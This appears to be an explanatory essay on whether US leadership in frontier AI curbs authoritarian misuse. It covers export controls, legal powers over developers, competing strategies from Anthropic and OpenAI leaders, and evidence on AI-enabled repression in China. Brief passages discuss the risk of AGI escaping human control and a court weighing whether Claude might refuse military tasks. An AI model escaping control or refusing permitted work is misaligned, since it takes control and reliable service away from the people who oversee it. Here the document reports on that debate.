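# Whether democratic leadership in frontier AI limits authoritarian misuse, and how competition for the lead affects safety

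## What counts as democratic development and authoritarian misuse?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can write text and software, interpret images and work through long tasks on a computer. A few companies build them, nearly all in the United States and China. Many American executives and officials make the democratic-lead argument, which holds that developers in democracies should stay ahead because authoritarian governments would use the technology for repression. Its advocates include Anthropic and OpenAI, two US developers that would gain commercially from the policies they recommend. Testing the argument requires clear definitions, because people use "democratic" for at least three different things, and "authoritarian" can describe either a kind of government or a kind of act.

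The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into a single index of model capability. On that index, US companies have built every leading model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. The American developers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the Chinese ones include DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot and Z.ai. The split is more even among notable models, of which Stanford University's AI Index counted 50 American and 30 Chinese for 2025, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*. The United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing power behind frontier models, according to a chart Dror Poleg drew from Epoch's data.

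That computing power, or compute, consists of the chips and computing time that developers use to train and run models. The United States hosts 5,427 data centres, according to Stanford HAI, the institute behind the AI Index, but a single Taiwanese manufacturer makes most of the chips inside them. Because so few firms can make such chips, governments can ration them through export controls, which are legal limits on selling chips, chipmaking equipment or models to named countries or buyers. US law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them, so Chinese companies can rent time on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, recommends that Washington close this gap.

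The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can run and alter it. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires similar abilities. Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of distilling American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

### Three meanings of "democratic"

A company may call its AI democratic because the company is based in a democracy, but this shows only which state can give it orders. AI may also be democratic because an elected government controls it by owning, commissioning or regulating it. Or the word may mean that AI is available to everyone, as when a company "democratises" image editing by giving the tool away.

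*Democratising AI* (2023), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, makes finer distinctions, between democratising AI use, development, profits and governance. Use and development are about who can work with the technology, and profits about who shares in the proceeds. All three come close to meaning "more accessible". Governance is about who decides, and the public might decide to restrict access. *Democratising AI* therefore cautions against using the word "democratisation" loosely. *4 ways to think about democratizing AI*, a summary of a blog post by Elizabeth Seger, gives an example of the conflict. Stability AI released its image generator, Stable Diffusion, for anyone to use and modify, which immediately widened access, including for people who wanted to make fake and damaging images of real individuals. But one company had made the decision for everybody, and Seger doubts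 that this was a step towards democratic governance.

The argument in Anthropic's paper shifts from who controls advanced AI to where it is developed. Anthropic reasons that the political systems that produce the most advanced AI will shape the rules for it, and that this responsibility "should rest with democratically elected governments". It then recommends tighter export controls, action against distillation, and support for sales of American AI abroad, and hopes for a future in which a small number of developers, all in the United States, lead the field. None of these measures gives an elected government or its voters any new say over what those developers build or whom they serve. To connect the recommendations with the premise, a reader has to assume that elected governments can steer the companies on their soil and will do so within the law, which may be true but needs its own evidence.

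A month later, on 12 June 2026, the two meanings diverged in practice when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This was about as direct as an elected government's control of AI can be. Anthropic complied but objected. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a transparent and fair process set out in statute. So even "control by an elected government" can mean either control by whoever holds office or control under rules that also bind the office-holder.

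If "democratic" means available to everyone, the Chinese developers that publish their weights have been more democratic than the American companies that keep theirs secret. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, the strongest open-weight model for cyber tasks in October 2026 came from China's Z.ai. Anthropic considers such releases dangerous because anyone can remove the safeguards, though it also observes that Chinese developers now seem to be keeping their best models to themselves. Someone can therefore consistently favour "democratic AI" in the sense of AI built in democracies and oppose it in the sense of AI open to everyone, as long as they say which they mean.

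### Misuse defined by the act

Authoritarian misuse is the use of AI by people in power, under any type of government, to carry out mass surveillance, censorship or persecution, or to escape legal and electoral limits. If only dictatorships could commit it, keeping AI in democracies would prevent it by definition, and no evidence could count against the argument for a democratic lead. Labels for governments are also unstable because indices of democracy grade countries by degree and revise those grades, including the grade for the United States.

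The most familiar kind of authoritarian misuse is domestic repression, in which a government uses AI against people under its own rule. Anthropic's main example is Xinjiang, the region in western China where state security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications to control ethnic minorities. A government that sells such tools to another makes it easier for the buyer to repress its own people.

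Repression of people abroad targets exiles, emigrants and foreign critics who live under another state's law. A security service might use a language model to read thousands of diaspora accounts in several languages, pick out the organisers, and send threats that mention their relatives. Unlike victims of domestic repression, these people have a second government that could protect them, and the repressing state's own courts and press matter less. Ordinary espionage, such as hacking a foreign ministry or stealing a chip design, may do great harm but falls outside the category because it does not persecute anyone.

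The remaining kind of misuse occurs when leaders of a democracy use AI to escape legal limits. A president might use software to compile files on political opponents without warrants, or give an AI system work that officials would refuse to do. The leader may have won a fair election, and the developer may be a domestic company with a government contract. A lead over China does nothing to prevent this, and a more capable domestic model could make it easier.

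Continuous monitoring of a whole population is authoritarian misuse even if a parliament has approved it, whereas a search of one suspect's messages under a judge's warrant is not. Rules on content are harder to classify. One article of China's AI rules bans output that incites subversion or damages the nation's image, which is political censorship, but it also bans the promotion of terrorism and ethnic hatred, which many democracies restrict too.

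### What each state can make a developer do

The developer's jurisdiction is the state whose laws and officials can compel, restrict or punish the company that builds a model. In China, the broadest such power comes from the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support and assist state intelligence work, and to keep secret what they learn of it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand help. Articles 16 and 17 let their officers, with the right papers, enter restricted premises, question people, examine or take files, and requisition communications equipment and buildings. The state must pay compensation for what it requisitions. Anyone who obstructs the officers risks dismissal, up to fifteen days' detention, or prosecution. The law does not mention AI, though "files" could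 plausibly cover a developer's user records or model weights.

The same law forbids agencies to exceed their powers and gives anyone the right to report abuses. The authority that receives a report must investigate promptly and tell the complainant the result. But the law names no court to hear these complaints and no procedure for contesting a demand before complying. A complaint is also unlikely to reach a neutral body. The Canadian intelligence service's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions* says the law makes clear that the agencies support the rule of the Communist Party.

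Separate rules cover what AI services tell the public. The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023, require providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values". Providers whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. A technical standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, sets out what the assessment covers, from the training data to the finished model. Inspectors may require a provider to explain where its data came from, how its staff labelled them and how its algorithms work.

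Article 14 of the Measures requires a provider that finds illegal output to stop it, retrain the model and notify the authorities. If users are engaging in illegal activity, the provider must also restrict or suspend them, keep the records and report to the authorities. Since incitement to subversion is illegal in China, a company that runs a chatbot may have to report a customer for what they asked it to write. Penalties for providers range from warnings to suspension of the service and, for crimes, prosecution.

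The Measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China and exempt research and internal use, so a company can train and study a model that it could never release there. Researchers have measured whether the content rules change how Chinese models behave. The regulator can arrange technical blocking of a foreign service, but it has no comparable power over the foreign company's staff and records. The Measures allow users to complain about a provider, but they give a provider no route to a court to contest a regulator's decision. They leave open whether it could sue under China's general law on administrative litigation.

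American officials cannot invoke a general duty to assist like the one in Article 7. They use narrower powers, most commonly the subpoena, a formal demand for documents or testimony. Courts, grand juries, congressional committees and many agencies can issue subpoenas. A subpoena can force a developer to hand over records but not to build anything, and the developer can usually ask a judge to cancel or narrow it.

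Procurement terms, the conditions a government attaches to what it buys, in theory bind only companies that want its business. A dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War shows that the pressure can extend further. Anthropic insisted on contractual limits to the government's use of its models and said so publicly. In March 2026 the department designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The designation reached beyond the department's own purchases, because its contractors may have to report Anthropic's products and remove them from their work for the department.

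Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached different conclusions. In August a federal district court in California found the designation unlawful under one statute. The judge accepted that the department may choose its suppliers, but held that it had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against protected speech and the Fifth by denying Anthropic a proper hearing beforehand. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority asked only whether the decision was reasonable, and read ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The majority required no evidence of bad intent and found it sufficient that Claude, Anthropic's model, might refuse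 a task during military operations.

Anthropic petitioned the full appeals court on 13 October. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the petition on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. A US developer can thus publicly refuse the military, put its case to a judge and win at least part of it, which is a real difference from China. But the protection was weakest where the government argued urgency and security, the grounds that an official intent on misuse would probably choose.

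Export orders leave a company with less recourse. The Commerce Department issued the 12 June order by letter, as a US official confirmed in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The letter, which the government never published, gave no details of the security concern. It covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut both models down for all customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the likely basis. That act lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce had often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but never one this broad.

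Congress exempted most of the department's work under the act from the Administrative Procedure Act, including its chapter on judicial review, the usual basis for suing a federal agency. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or exceeds the department's authority, but both are harder to prove than an ordinary error. In this case, Commerce dropped the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

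DW reported that OpenAI, meanwhile, received only a request to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. A company that agrees to a request has no order to challenge in court. The constitutional protections similarly shield a developer from coercion but do little for the public when the developer cooperates willingly.

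## Why might it matter which country leads?

An American developer has more room to resist its government than a Chinese one, and advocates of a democratic lead build on that difference. Their strongest argument is that AI could free rulers from depending on the loyalty of the people who carry out repression. A ruler who wants to watch and punish a whole population needs many police, censors and informers, and some of them will refuse orders, leak or change sides. AI could do much of their work. The first government to have such systems could make its rule very hard to overturn, and might go on to dominate other countries. No single company or country can prevent this by declining to build the technology, because others would carry on. Advocates conclude that it is safer if the first governments to have it are ones that voters can remove and judges can overrule.

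### From a national commission to company policy

In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. In its 2021 final report, the commission treated competition with China as a contest of values as well as power, and urged the United States to stay two generations ahead in chipmaking.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in a *Washington Post* article of July 2024 that there were only two possible outcomes. Either a coalition of the United States and its allies would spread the benefits of AI and open up access to it, or authoritarian governments would use it to entrench and extend their power. *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’* (Ma, 2024) reports that he also expected authoritarian governments that led in AI to build new cyberweapons and to force companies in the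 United States and elsewhere to hand over user data. Altman proposed better security for the coalition's AI, many more data centres and power plants, a policy on export controls and foreign investment, and new international arrangements for setting norms.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a more ambitious plan that October in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy, since it would improve propaganda and surveillance. His "current guess" at a remedy was an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure the AI supply chain, scale up quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority, and would share the benefits of AI with any country that supported its strategy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, and would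 eventually do better by giving up competing and taking the same deal. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed, when liberal democracy seemed to many people to have won for good. He credited a forthcoming paper from the research organisation RAND with roughly the same strategy.

In a further stage of the plan, Amodei imagined AI services inside autocracies that no dictator could block and that would give every dissident expert advice on how to bring down a regime. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* (Corr, 2025) welcomed this as a way to democratise China peacefully. Beijing would receive AI's medical and economic benefits if it stopped its aggression towards Taiwan, Japan, India and in the South China Sea, and the same technology would then defeat its censorship. Corr accepts that this is possible only if democracies secure a monopoly on the most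 powerful AI. He does not explain why Beijing would agree to these terms if it knew that the technology would then be used to defeat its censorship.

People can support a democratic lead in AI and still worry that democracies could misuse it. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei ranked the actors he feared most: the Chinese Communist Party, then democracies with advanced AI, then undemocratic countries with large data centres, then AI companies, including his own. He wanted to arm democracies with AI, but to forbid them outright from using it for domestic mass surveillance or mass propaganda.

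### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

In its May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic illustrated the argument with two scenarios for 2028. It expects that by then AI may amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase it explained after the 2025 Paris AI summit as something like a new state full of highly intelligent people.

In the favourable scenario, Washington has tightened its controls on chips and chipmaking tools, funded serious enforcement against smuggling, and disrupted distillation. In 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and the gap is growing. Much of the world economy runs on American AI, and Chinese AI firms compete abroad only in a few autocracies. Democracies use their models to find and fix weaknesses in their networks, and the size of the American advantage deters aggression. The lead also attracts allies and scientists, who strengthen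 it further. Washington gains leverage over Beijing on AI governance, strategic competition and trade.

In the unfavourable scenario, American officials leave the loopholes open or loosen the controls. Chinese developers stay only a few months behind by distilling American models, renting computing power abroad and buying American chips, and they use American models to speed up their research. Their models are slightly weaker, but Beijing gets them into factories, government offices and the armed forces faster. Chinese military hackers gain further access to infrastructure in the United States and most other countries. Data centres from Huawei and Alibaba spread through poorer countries because they are cheap and good enough, which gives the Chinese Communist Party influence there.

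America leads in both of Anthropic's scenarios, narrowly in one and by a wide margin in the other, although Anthropic's introduction to the paper refers to Chinese firms "even overtaking America". The narrow lead is the unfavourable scenario, and it looks much like the present, since Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023. Anthropic attributes most of the damage in that scenario to quick adoption, cheap exports and hacking, so a country could do much of it without having the best model.

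The lead of 12 to 24 months is Anthropic's own estimate. It cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output of computing power at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027, and a study estimating that America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if controls tighten. Anthropic does not show how such a gap in compute translates into months. Even a two-year lead in 2028 would leave China with the equivalent of American models from 2026. Those might include Claude Mythos Preview, which is skilled at finding software vulnerabilities and which Anthropic released only to selected partners.

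Anthropic also expects that leading models with democratic values will make it harder for authoritarian states to use AI against civil liberties. It does not explain how an American model would limit what Chinese police can do with a Chinese one.

### Five ways a lead could protect civil liberties

People who say that a democratic lead in AI protects civil liberties usually have several mechanisms in mind. Each depends on a different premise, so evidence against one may not weaken the others.

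The simplest reason is that a democratic lead might delay authoritarian governments' access to new capabilities. If American developers reach a capability eighteen months before Chinese developers do, Chinese security agencies have to wait that long for it, and everyone else can use the time to repair software or pass laws. The delay limits repression only if the capabilities that make repression worse are frontier ones. A censor who needs to sort posts or match faces may do well enough with a two-year-old model. The case for delay would be weaker if new repressive systems ran on old or freely available models, or if Chinese developers kept pace through leaks of chips and know-how.

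Delay would matter far more if AI sped up its own development. Amodei worries that each generation of AI will help build the next, so whoever is ahead when this begins may gain a permanent lead. Anthropic, by contrast, rejects the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, and expects an ongoing contest. A short lead at the right moment could be decisive if Amodei is right, but in an ongoing contest it would only give the leader more time. A gap that stayed at around seven months while AI did more and more of the research would be evidence against a runaway lead.

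Developers in democracies might also refuse to help with repression. For this to work, a developer must be willing to refuse, be able to detect what its customers are doing, and survive the consequences. The customer must also have no good alternative. A police agency that loses access to an American model loses little if it can install a comparable Chinese one the same week, so refusal protects people only where the lead is large. American developers signing surveillance contracts would be evidence against this mechanism, as would American models carrying out repressive requests as readily as Chinese ones. Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War is evidence for both sides, because the company refused and the government punished it.

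Courts, the press and elections can punish abuse after the fact, provided that someone discovers it and that judges or voters act while they can still hold the abusers to account. AI makes both conditions harder to meet. Amodei points out that AI tools need very few operators, which leaves fewer potential whistleblowers. He also doubts that existing law covers every abuse. The US government could probably record conversations in public places without violating the constitution, and AI could now transcribe and combine them into a picture of most citizens' loyalties. A secret programme that ran for years, or one that was exposed without anyone losing office, would be evidence that these checks are failing. The checks also depend little on which country leads in AI. A democracy two years behind China would still have the same courts and newspapers, and these don't protect people in Xinjiang.

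Advocates expect the leading country to write the rules and technical standards that others adopt. For this to limit authoritarian misuse, other countries must need the leader's products enough to accept its terms, and those terms must protect civil liberties. The European Union is some evidence against the theory, since it passed the most extensive AI law of any large democracy without having a frontier developer. Market size may matter more than technical leadership. The evidence would be stronger if governments had bought American AI and used it for surveillance without breaking any condition of sale, because they would have accepted both the technology and the rules that came with it.

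Finally, the leader might deter attacks or bargain for better behaviour. This is the mechanism behind the entente, and it is the most demanding one. The lead has to be large enough to change what Beijing is willing to concede, and Washington has to use its leverage for civil liberties rather than for trade or Taiwan. Offering benefits also becomes less effective as the gap shrinks, because a government that can build a similar model within the year has little reason to make political concessions for access to one. It would count against the bargaining claim if the United States held a clear lead and never raised repression in its negotiations, and against deterrence if Beijing responded to pressure by retaliating and speeding up its own development.

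### Spreading American AI or keeping chips scarce

Altman and Amodei agree about the threat but draw nearly opposite conclusions about exports. According to The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch*, Altman wants American AI to reach other countries before an authoritarian alternative does, and believes that a technology's values spread with it. Consistent with this view, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss, in August 2025. Amodei argued earlier that year that only well-enforced export controls could keep China from acquiring millions of chips. When China's DeepSeek trained a strong model cheaply, he did not see this as a reason to relax the controls.

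Altman and Amodei disagree about what a foreign buyer gets with an American chip. Altman believes the buyer joins an American system and comes to depend on it, while Amodei believes the buyer gets computing power it can use for anything. Some people defend chip sales to China as a way to spread American technology. Amodei compares this to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings.

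Their positions overlap more than this suggests. Altman's 2024 article included export controls among its proposals, and Anthropic wants Washington to promote American AI hardware and models worldwide. Anthropic also argues that limiting China's supply of chips helps American exports, because if China can buy or rent American chips for its own needs, Huawei can send its older chips abroad and compete for customers there. The two companies differ most over less clear-cut cases, such as open-weight models, which both friends and adversaries can use, and data centres in friendly autocracies, which the host government could seize.

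Each policy also suits the company that proposes it. The Next Web observes that Altman's list of friendly states is a fair description of OpenAI's potential market, and that Anthropic benefits if caution and restricted access make its products hard to copy. These interests are a reason to check both companies' factual claims against other sources, but they do not show which company is right.

### How would a lead in models become domination?

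Amodei repeated the warning about China in September 2026, in an essay that otherwise called for slower development. He wrote that Chinese projects would risk losing control of their AI, and that if they kept control, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) calls this reasoning incomplete. Different countries may lead in model benchmarks, hacking, robotics, manufacturing and adoption. A country with a better model still needs minerals, factories, engineers and trained military units to field drones. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he wants advocates to specify which capability they mean, whether the other side could counter it, and how long the advantage would last.

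The argument that it matters which country leads is strongest for hacking. Anthropic considers what would have happened if a Chinese developer had built a model like Mythos Preview first. The Chinese Communist Party would have had early access to a system that finds software vulnerabilities and chains them together, and could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone fixed the flaws. Such an attack needs little besides software and computing power, so a lead of a few months could matter. The argument is weaker for drones. Amodei expects AI to speed up their design and manufacture, which is plausible but still a forecast, and Anthropic accepts that a country that adopts AI faster could make up for having weaker models.

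Bauschard also accuses Amodei of inconsistency for warning that AI may escape human control and then treating Chinese AI as an obedient weapon. The passage Bauschard quotes does not quite support this, since Amodei mentions loss of control first and presents domination as the danger only if China avoids losing control. The complaint is stronger when applied to the United States, because an American lead is worth having only if Americans stay in control of the AI they build.

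An overwhelming lead might even start the war it is meant to prevent. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report in which FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or sabotage American AI if it believed American companies were close to human-level AI. Anthropic expects a large lead to deter aggression. Both could be right, since a lead might provoke China while it is still growing but deter it once established. Advocates of widening the gap would have to get through that first period, and Anthropic's scenarios don't cover how China would react during it.

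### Repression at home and threats abroad

Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* disputes the inference that China is dangerous to other countries because it is authoritarian. Authoritarianism describes how a government treats its own people, and the article argues that other countries should ask whether a government is aggressive. It considers the United States much worse than China by that measure, citing Vietnam, the wars after 2001, and more recent actions against Venezuela. It also faults Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one state arms for defence, its rival sees this as preparation for attack, and both end up less safe.

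The article is right that whether a government is repressive or elected does not determine whether it will invade its neighbours. Its comparison of records is less complete, since it never discusses Taiwan or Chinese hacking. Advocates can also reply that repression crosses borders when a government sells surveillance tools to other rulers or persecutes its own exiles. Anthropic objects to China's exports on these grounds.

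Advocates' second reply is that Chinese citizens' liberties matter whether or not China threatens anyone else. Amodei says the Chinese people are the most likely victims of the party's AI. But this reply makes the case for a lead harder to make. Amodei also warns that the world could divide into rival blocs, each with powerful AI and each able to repress its own population indefinitely. An American lead that protected only Americans and their allies would not rule out that outcome. To help people in China, the leader would have to delay repression there or negotiate to reduce it, and those mechanisms require the largest lead.

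### A race without a winner

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who works on AI safety, rejects the whole contest. *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024) calls the entente a "suicide race" because, unlike in an ordinary arms race, both sides lose if either one builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) before anyone knows how to control it. AGI means AI that can do essentially all mental work at least as well as people. Tegmark expects AGI to be built before anyone can control it, because companies are making AI more capable faster than researchers are learning to align it, that is, to give it goals that match human interests. He also thinks that an American sprint would virtually guarantee a Chinese one, and that both sides would then cut corners on safety.

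Tegmark's alternative is to develop, as fast as possible, "tool AI" that people can control and use for specific purposes, and to hold back AGI until its developers can show that it is safe. Regulators would demand numerical guarantees, as they do for jet engines and nuclear reactors. Each government would adopt such standards for its own protection, as it does with medicines, so governments would not need to trust each other at the start. The United States and China would later press other countries to follow. The plan works if both governments believe that AGI is uncontrollable. A government that thought its own developers could control AGI would see less reason to wait.

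The advocates accept that loss of control is possible but disagree with Tegmark about how likely it is. They also disagree with him about how a lead affects safety. Anthropic argues that a close contest pushes companies to release models early and makes governments reluctant to regulate, whereas a comfortable lead gives both room to be careful. That argument is reasonable for a lead that already exists, but Tegmark objects to how a country gets one, since the entente requires the coalition to scale quickly. Even with a lead, a company under commercial pressure at home might not slow down.

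A reader who replied to Tegmark said the underlying disagreement is whether loss of control or near-permanent authoritarian rule is the greater danger. Racing for the lead makes sense if it reduces the chance of lasting authoritarian rule by more than it raises the chance of losing control, after weighting each outcome by how bad it would be. Nobody has measured either probability. People can agree on every fact about chips and models and still disagree about racing, because those who most fear dictatorship tend to favour it and those who most fear uncontrolled AI tend to oppose it.

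### Choosing the right comparison

Advocates often defend an American lead by comparing it with a Chinese one. That comparison fits a proposal that the United States stop frontier AI development alone, because Chinese developers would then probably overtake it, but it doesn't fit most decisions that officials face. Advocates of stricter chip controls, for example, have to show that a lead of a year or two protects civil liberties better than the present lead of several months, or than parity. Some of the benefits might not grow with the lead, and trying to widen it could provoke retaliation.

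The relevant alternative to racing faster is an agreed limit on what either country builds, which Altman's two options leave out. Amodei used to be sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he proposes that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify compliance. In the meantime, he would slow American development only as far as the lead over China allows. President Trump opposed slowing down on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*).

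It is fair to compare one country's lead with an agreed limit only if the parties could reach an agreement and check compliance. The way advocates argue affects the chance of that. Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to the *Straits Times*, doubts that China will negotiate with people who call it a grave danger, and suggests that both sides begin talks with what they stand to lose.

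Another strategy does not require winning the race or reaching an agreement. In the RAND paper *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to make its AI systems more resilient and to prepare for AI-enabled military threats, whatever path the technology takes. These defences would be useful whether the United States led, China led or the two were level, but they would do much less to protect people from their own government.

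## What does AI add to repression?

Advocates of a democratic lead fear that AI will free rulers from depending on police, censors and informers who may refuse orders. Anthropic argues that this dependence has historically limited the reach of authoritarian rule.

AI could help a ruler by saving labour or by making loyalty matter less, and evidence that it does one is not evidence that it does the other. Saving labour mostly lowers costs. Police with the budget to follow only a few hundred people have to choose them carefully, which leaves everyone else some freedom to talk. If software can watch each extra person for almost nothing, police no longer have to choose. Loyalty is harder to replace. People still have to make arrests and guard prisons, and officers who use AI for paperwork can refuse an order to shoot as easily as before. That risk goes away only if machines also carry out the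 violence, or if it requires so few people that the ruler can pick and watch every one of them.

Governments can also use AI to supervise the enforcers who remain. Prosecutors in Shanghai use a system built on language models that reviews evidence and recommends sentences. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), reports that prosecutors must explain their decision and send an approval form to a senior official if they want to drop a case the model would pursue, or if they prefer probation where it recommends prison. They can still be more lenient than the model recommends, but the decision is now recorded under their name.

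### What each kind of system does

Face recognition compares a face on camera with a database of known faces, so it can identify people even in a crowd. In 2020 a newspaper of China's Ministry of Public Security reported that a system in Hangzhou had matched a man in the street to a known fugitive and that officers had arrested him within 17 minutes. Face recognition relies on computer vision, which matured in the 2010s and does not depend on language models.

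Data fusion joins records about the same person or place from many sources. A single camera sighting is of little use, but police who can combine it with phone locations, bank records and travel history can have software flag anyone who fits a pattern. During China's protests against Covid lockdowns in 2022, the authorities visited the homes of people who had covered their faces and had never dealt with an officer. The same system can also do ordinary municipal work. One town in Shanghai ordered a platform from the technology company Baidu to spot illegally parked cars and raise an alarm when crowds gathered.

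Automated censorship began with lists of banned words. Newer systems estimate how likely a post, image or video is to break the rules, and block it, slow its spread or send it to a human reviewer. Ranking algorithms can also push a post so far down that almost nobody sees it, and its author may never know. Chinese law makes companies censor their users, so Baidu and Tencent sell these tools to smaller firms. Tencent's tools can scan workplace group chats.

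These older systems mostly label things. A language model can read a whole conversation, compare it with a person's file and draft a report for a superior, which is much of what a desk officer in a security service does.

### Does face recognition reduce protest?

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the most careful measurement of what AI adds to repression. It uses news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, and nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. It identifies the contracts in which police and other security agencies bought from face-recognition companies, then compares prefectures, the administrative areas below a province, quarter by quarter.

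Police in China bought more face recognition after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of the usual variation in the data), purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations, and purchases of surveillance cameras by about 0.4. Unrest might be more common in places that were about to buy anyway, so Beraja and colleagues also looked only at the unrest that local weather could predict on days when people were protesting elsewhere in China. A thunderstorm can prevent a protest but has no other obvious effect on whether police buy software. This method gave a larger effect, of 0.35 to 0.38. The size depends on how the algorithm randomly divides the data, and the median across a hundred such divisions was 0.24, much closer to the first estimate of 0.2.

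Whether the purchases then reduced protest is harder to establish, because police buy most where they expect trouble. The economists therefore asked whether weather that usually favours protest had less effect where police already owned more face recognition. With everything measured in standard deviations, their main estimate amounts to:

effect of favourable weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × (police stock of face recognition, relative to the average)

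The effect is 0.92 in a prefecture with an average stock and 0.69, a quarter less, in one with a stock one standard deviation above average. Where police had built up both face recognition and high-resolution cameras, the reduction was at least half, while cameras alone made no detectable difference. Face recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, didn't reduce unrest either, which suggests that the reduction came from police use rather than general modernisation.

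This is good evidence of a moderate effect, but it isn't conclusive. The main estimate is statistically significant only by a loose standard, though it meets a stricter one once the economists control for population. Police did not buy face recognition at random, and prefectures with more of it may also have repressed people in other ways. Controlling for police hiring barely changed the result. The economists do not claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

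Their data also bear on the argument about human enforcers. A year after buying face recognition, police departments were hiring significantly fewer officers, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This supports the claim about labour, but it doesn't show that the remaining officers became more obedient or that their obedience mattered less.

The contracts helped the suppliers too. Over the two years after a company won its first security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, it released about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. About half of these were for commercial customers. Such companies also became more likely to start exporting. A contract brings revenue and access to government data, which can cover a large population. One police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million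 people. The economists accept that most of the new products were small improvements, so the count somewhat overstates the progress. Still, spending on repression paid for some of China's AI development, and advocates of a democratic lead have to take into account that the Chinese police are an important customer for the country's AI companies.

*AI-tocracy* reports that Chinese companies held the top four places in the US government's ranking of face-recognition accuracy, so China did not need to catch up in that technology. The period studied also ended before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, so an American lead in language models could not have prevented whatever effect AI had on Chinese protests in those years.

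### Xinjiang

The best-documented case of repression that combines data from many sources is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang. It gathers information from face-recognition cameras, devices that detect phones over wifi, police checkpoints, bank records and home visits, according to SecurityWeek. It then flags people it rates as threatening, and officials investigate them. Human Rights Watch reported in 2018 that the authorities had detained some of those flagged and sent them to political education camps and other facilities. Between January 2018 and February 2019, it reverse-engineered the mobile app that police and other officials use to communicate with the platform, to find out which behaviour and which people the system targeted (Human Rights Watch, 2019).

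The campaign subjected 13 million Turkic Muslims to heightened repression. Experts cited by the United Nations estimated that up to one million were held in the camps. Nobody knows how many of them would have been free without the software, because the government was already committed to mass detention.

Early versions of the platform wrongly classed some people as high-risk or mistook them for someone else, but Ryan and colleagues note that the authorities ordered police to follow it without question. The system replaced officers' judgement more than their labour. Officials still staffed the checkpoints, visited the homes and made the arrests, but an officer who might have spared a neighbour was now under orders to follow the platform's instructions. This is closer to the fear about loyalty than anything in the national data. Those data also miss part of Xinjiang, because the main analysis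 in *AI-tocracy* leaves out purchases by provincial governments, which made almost 40% of the region's security contracts for face recognition.

Xinjiang is a strong example of AI helping a government persecute people. But the platform used there was running by 2018, long before today's frontier models, so the case can't show that repression needs them.

### Language models in policing and censorship

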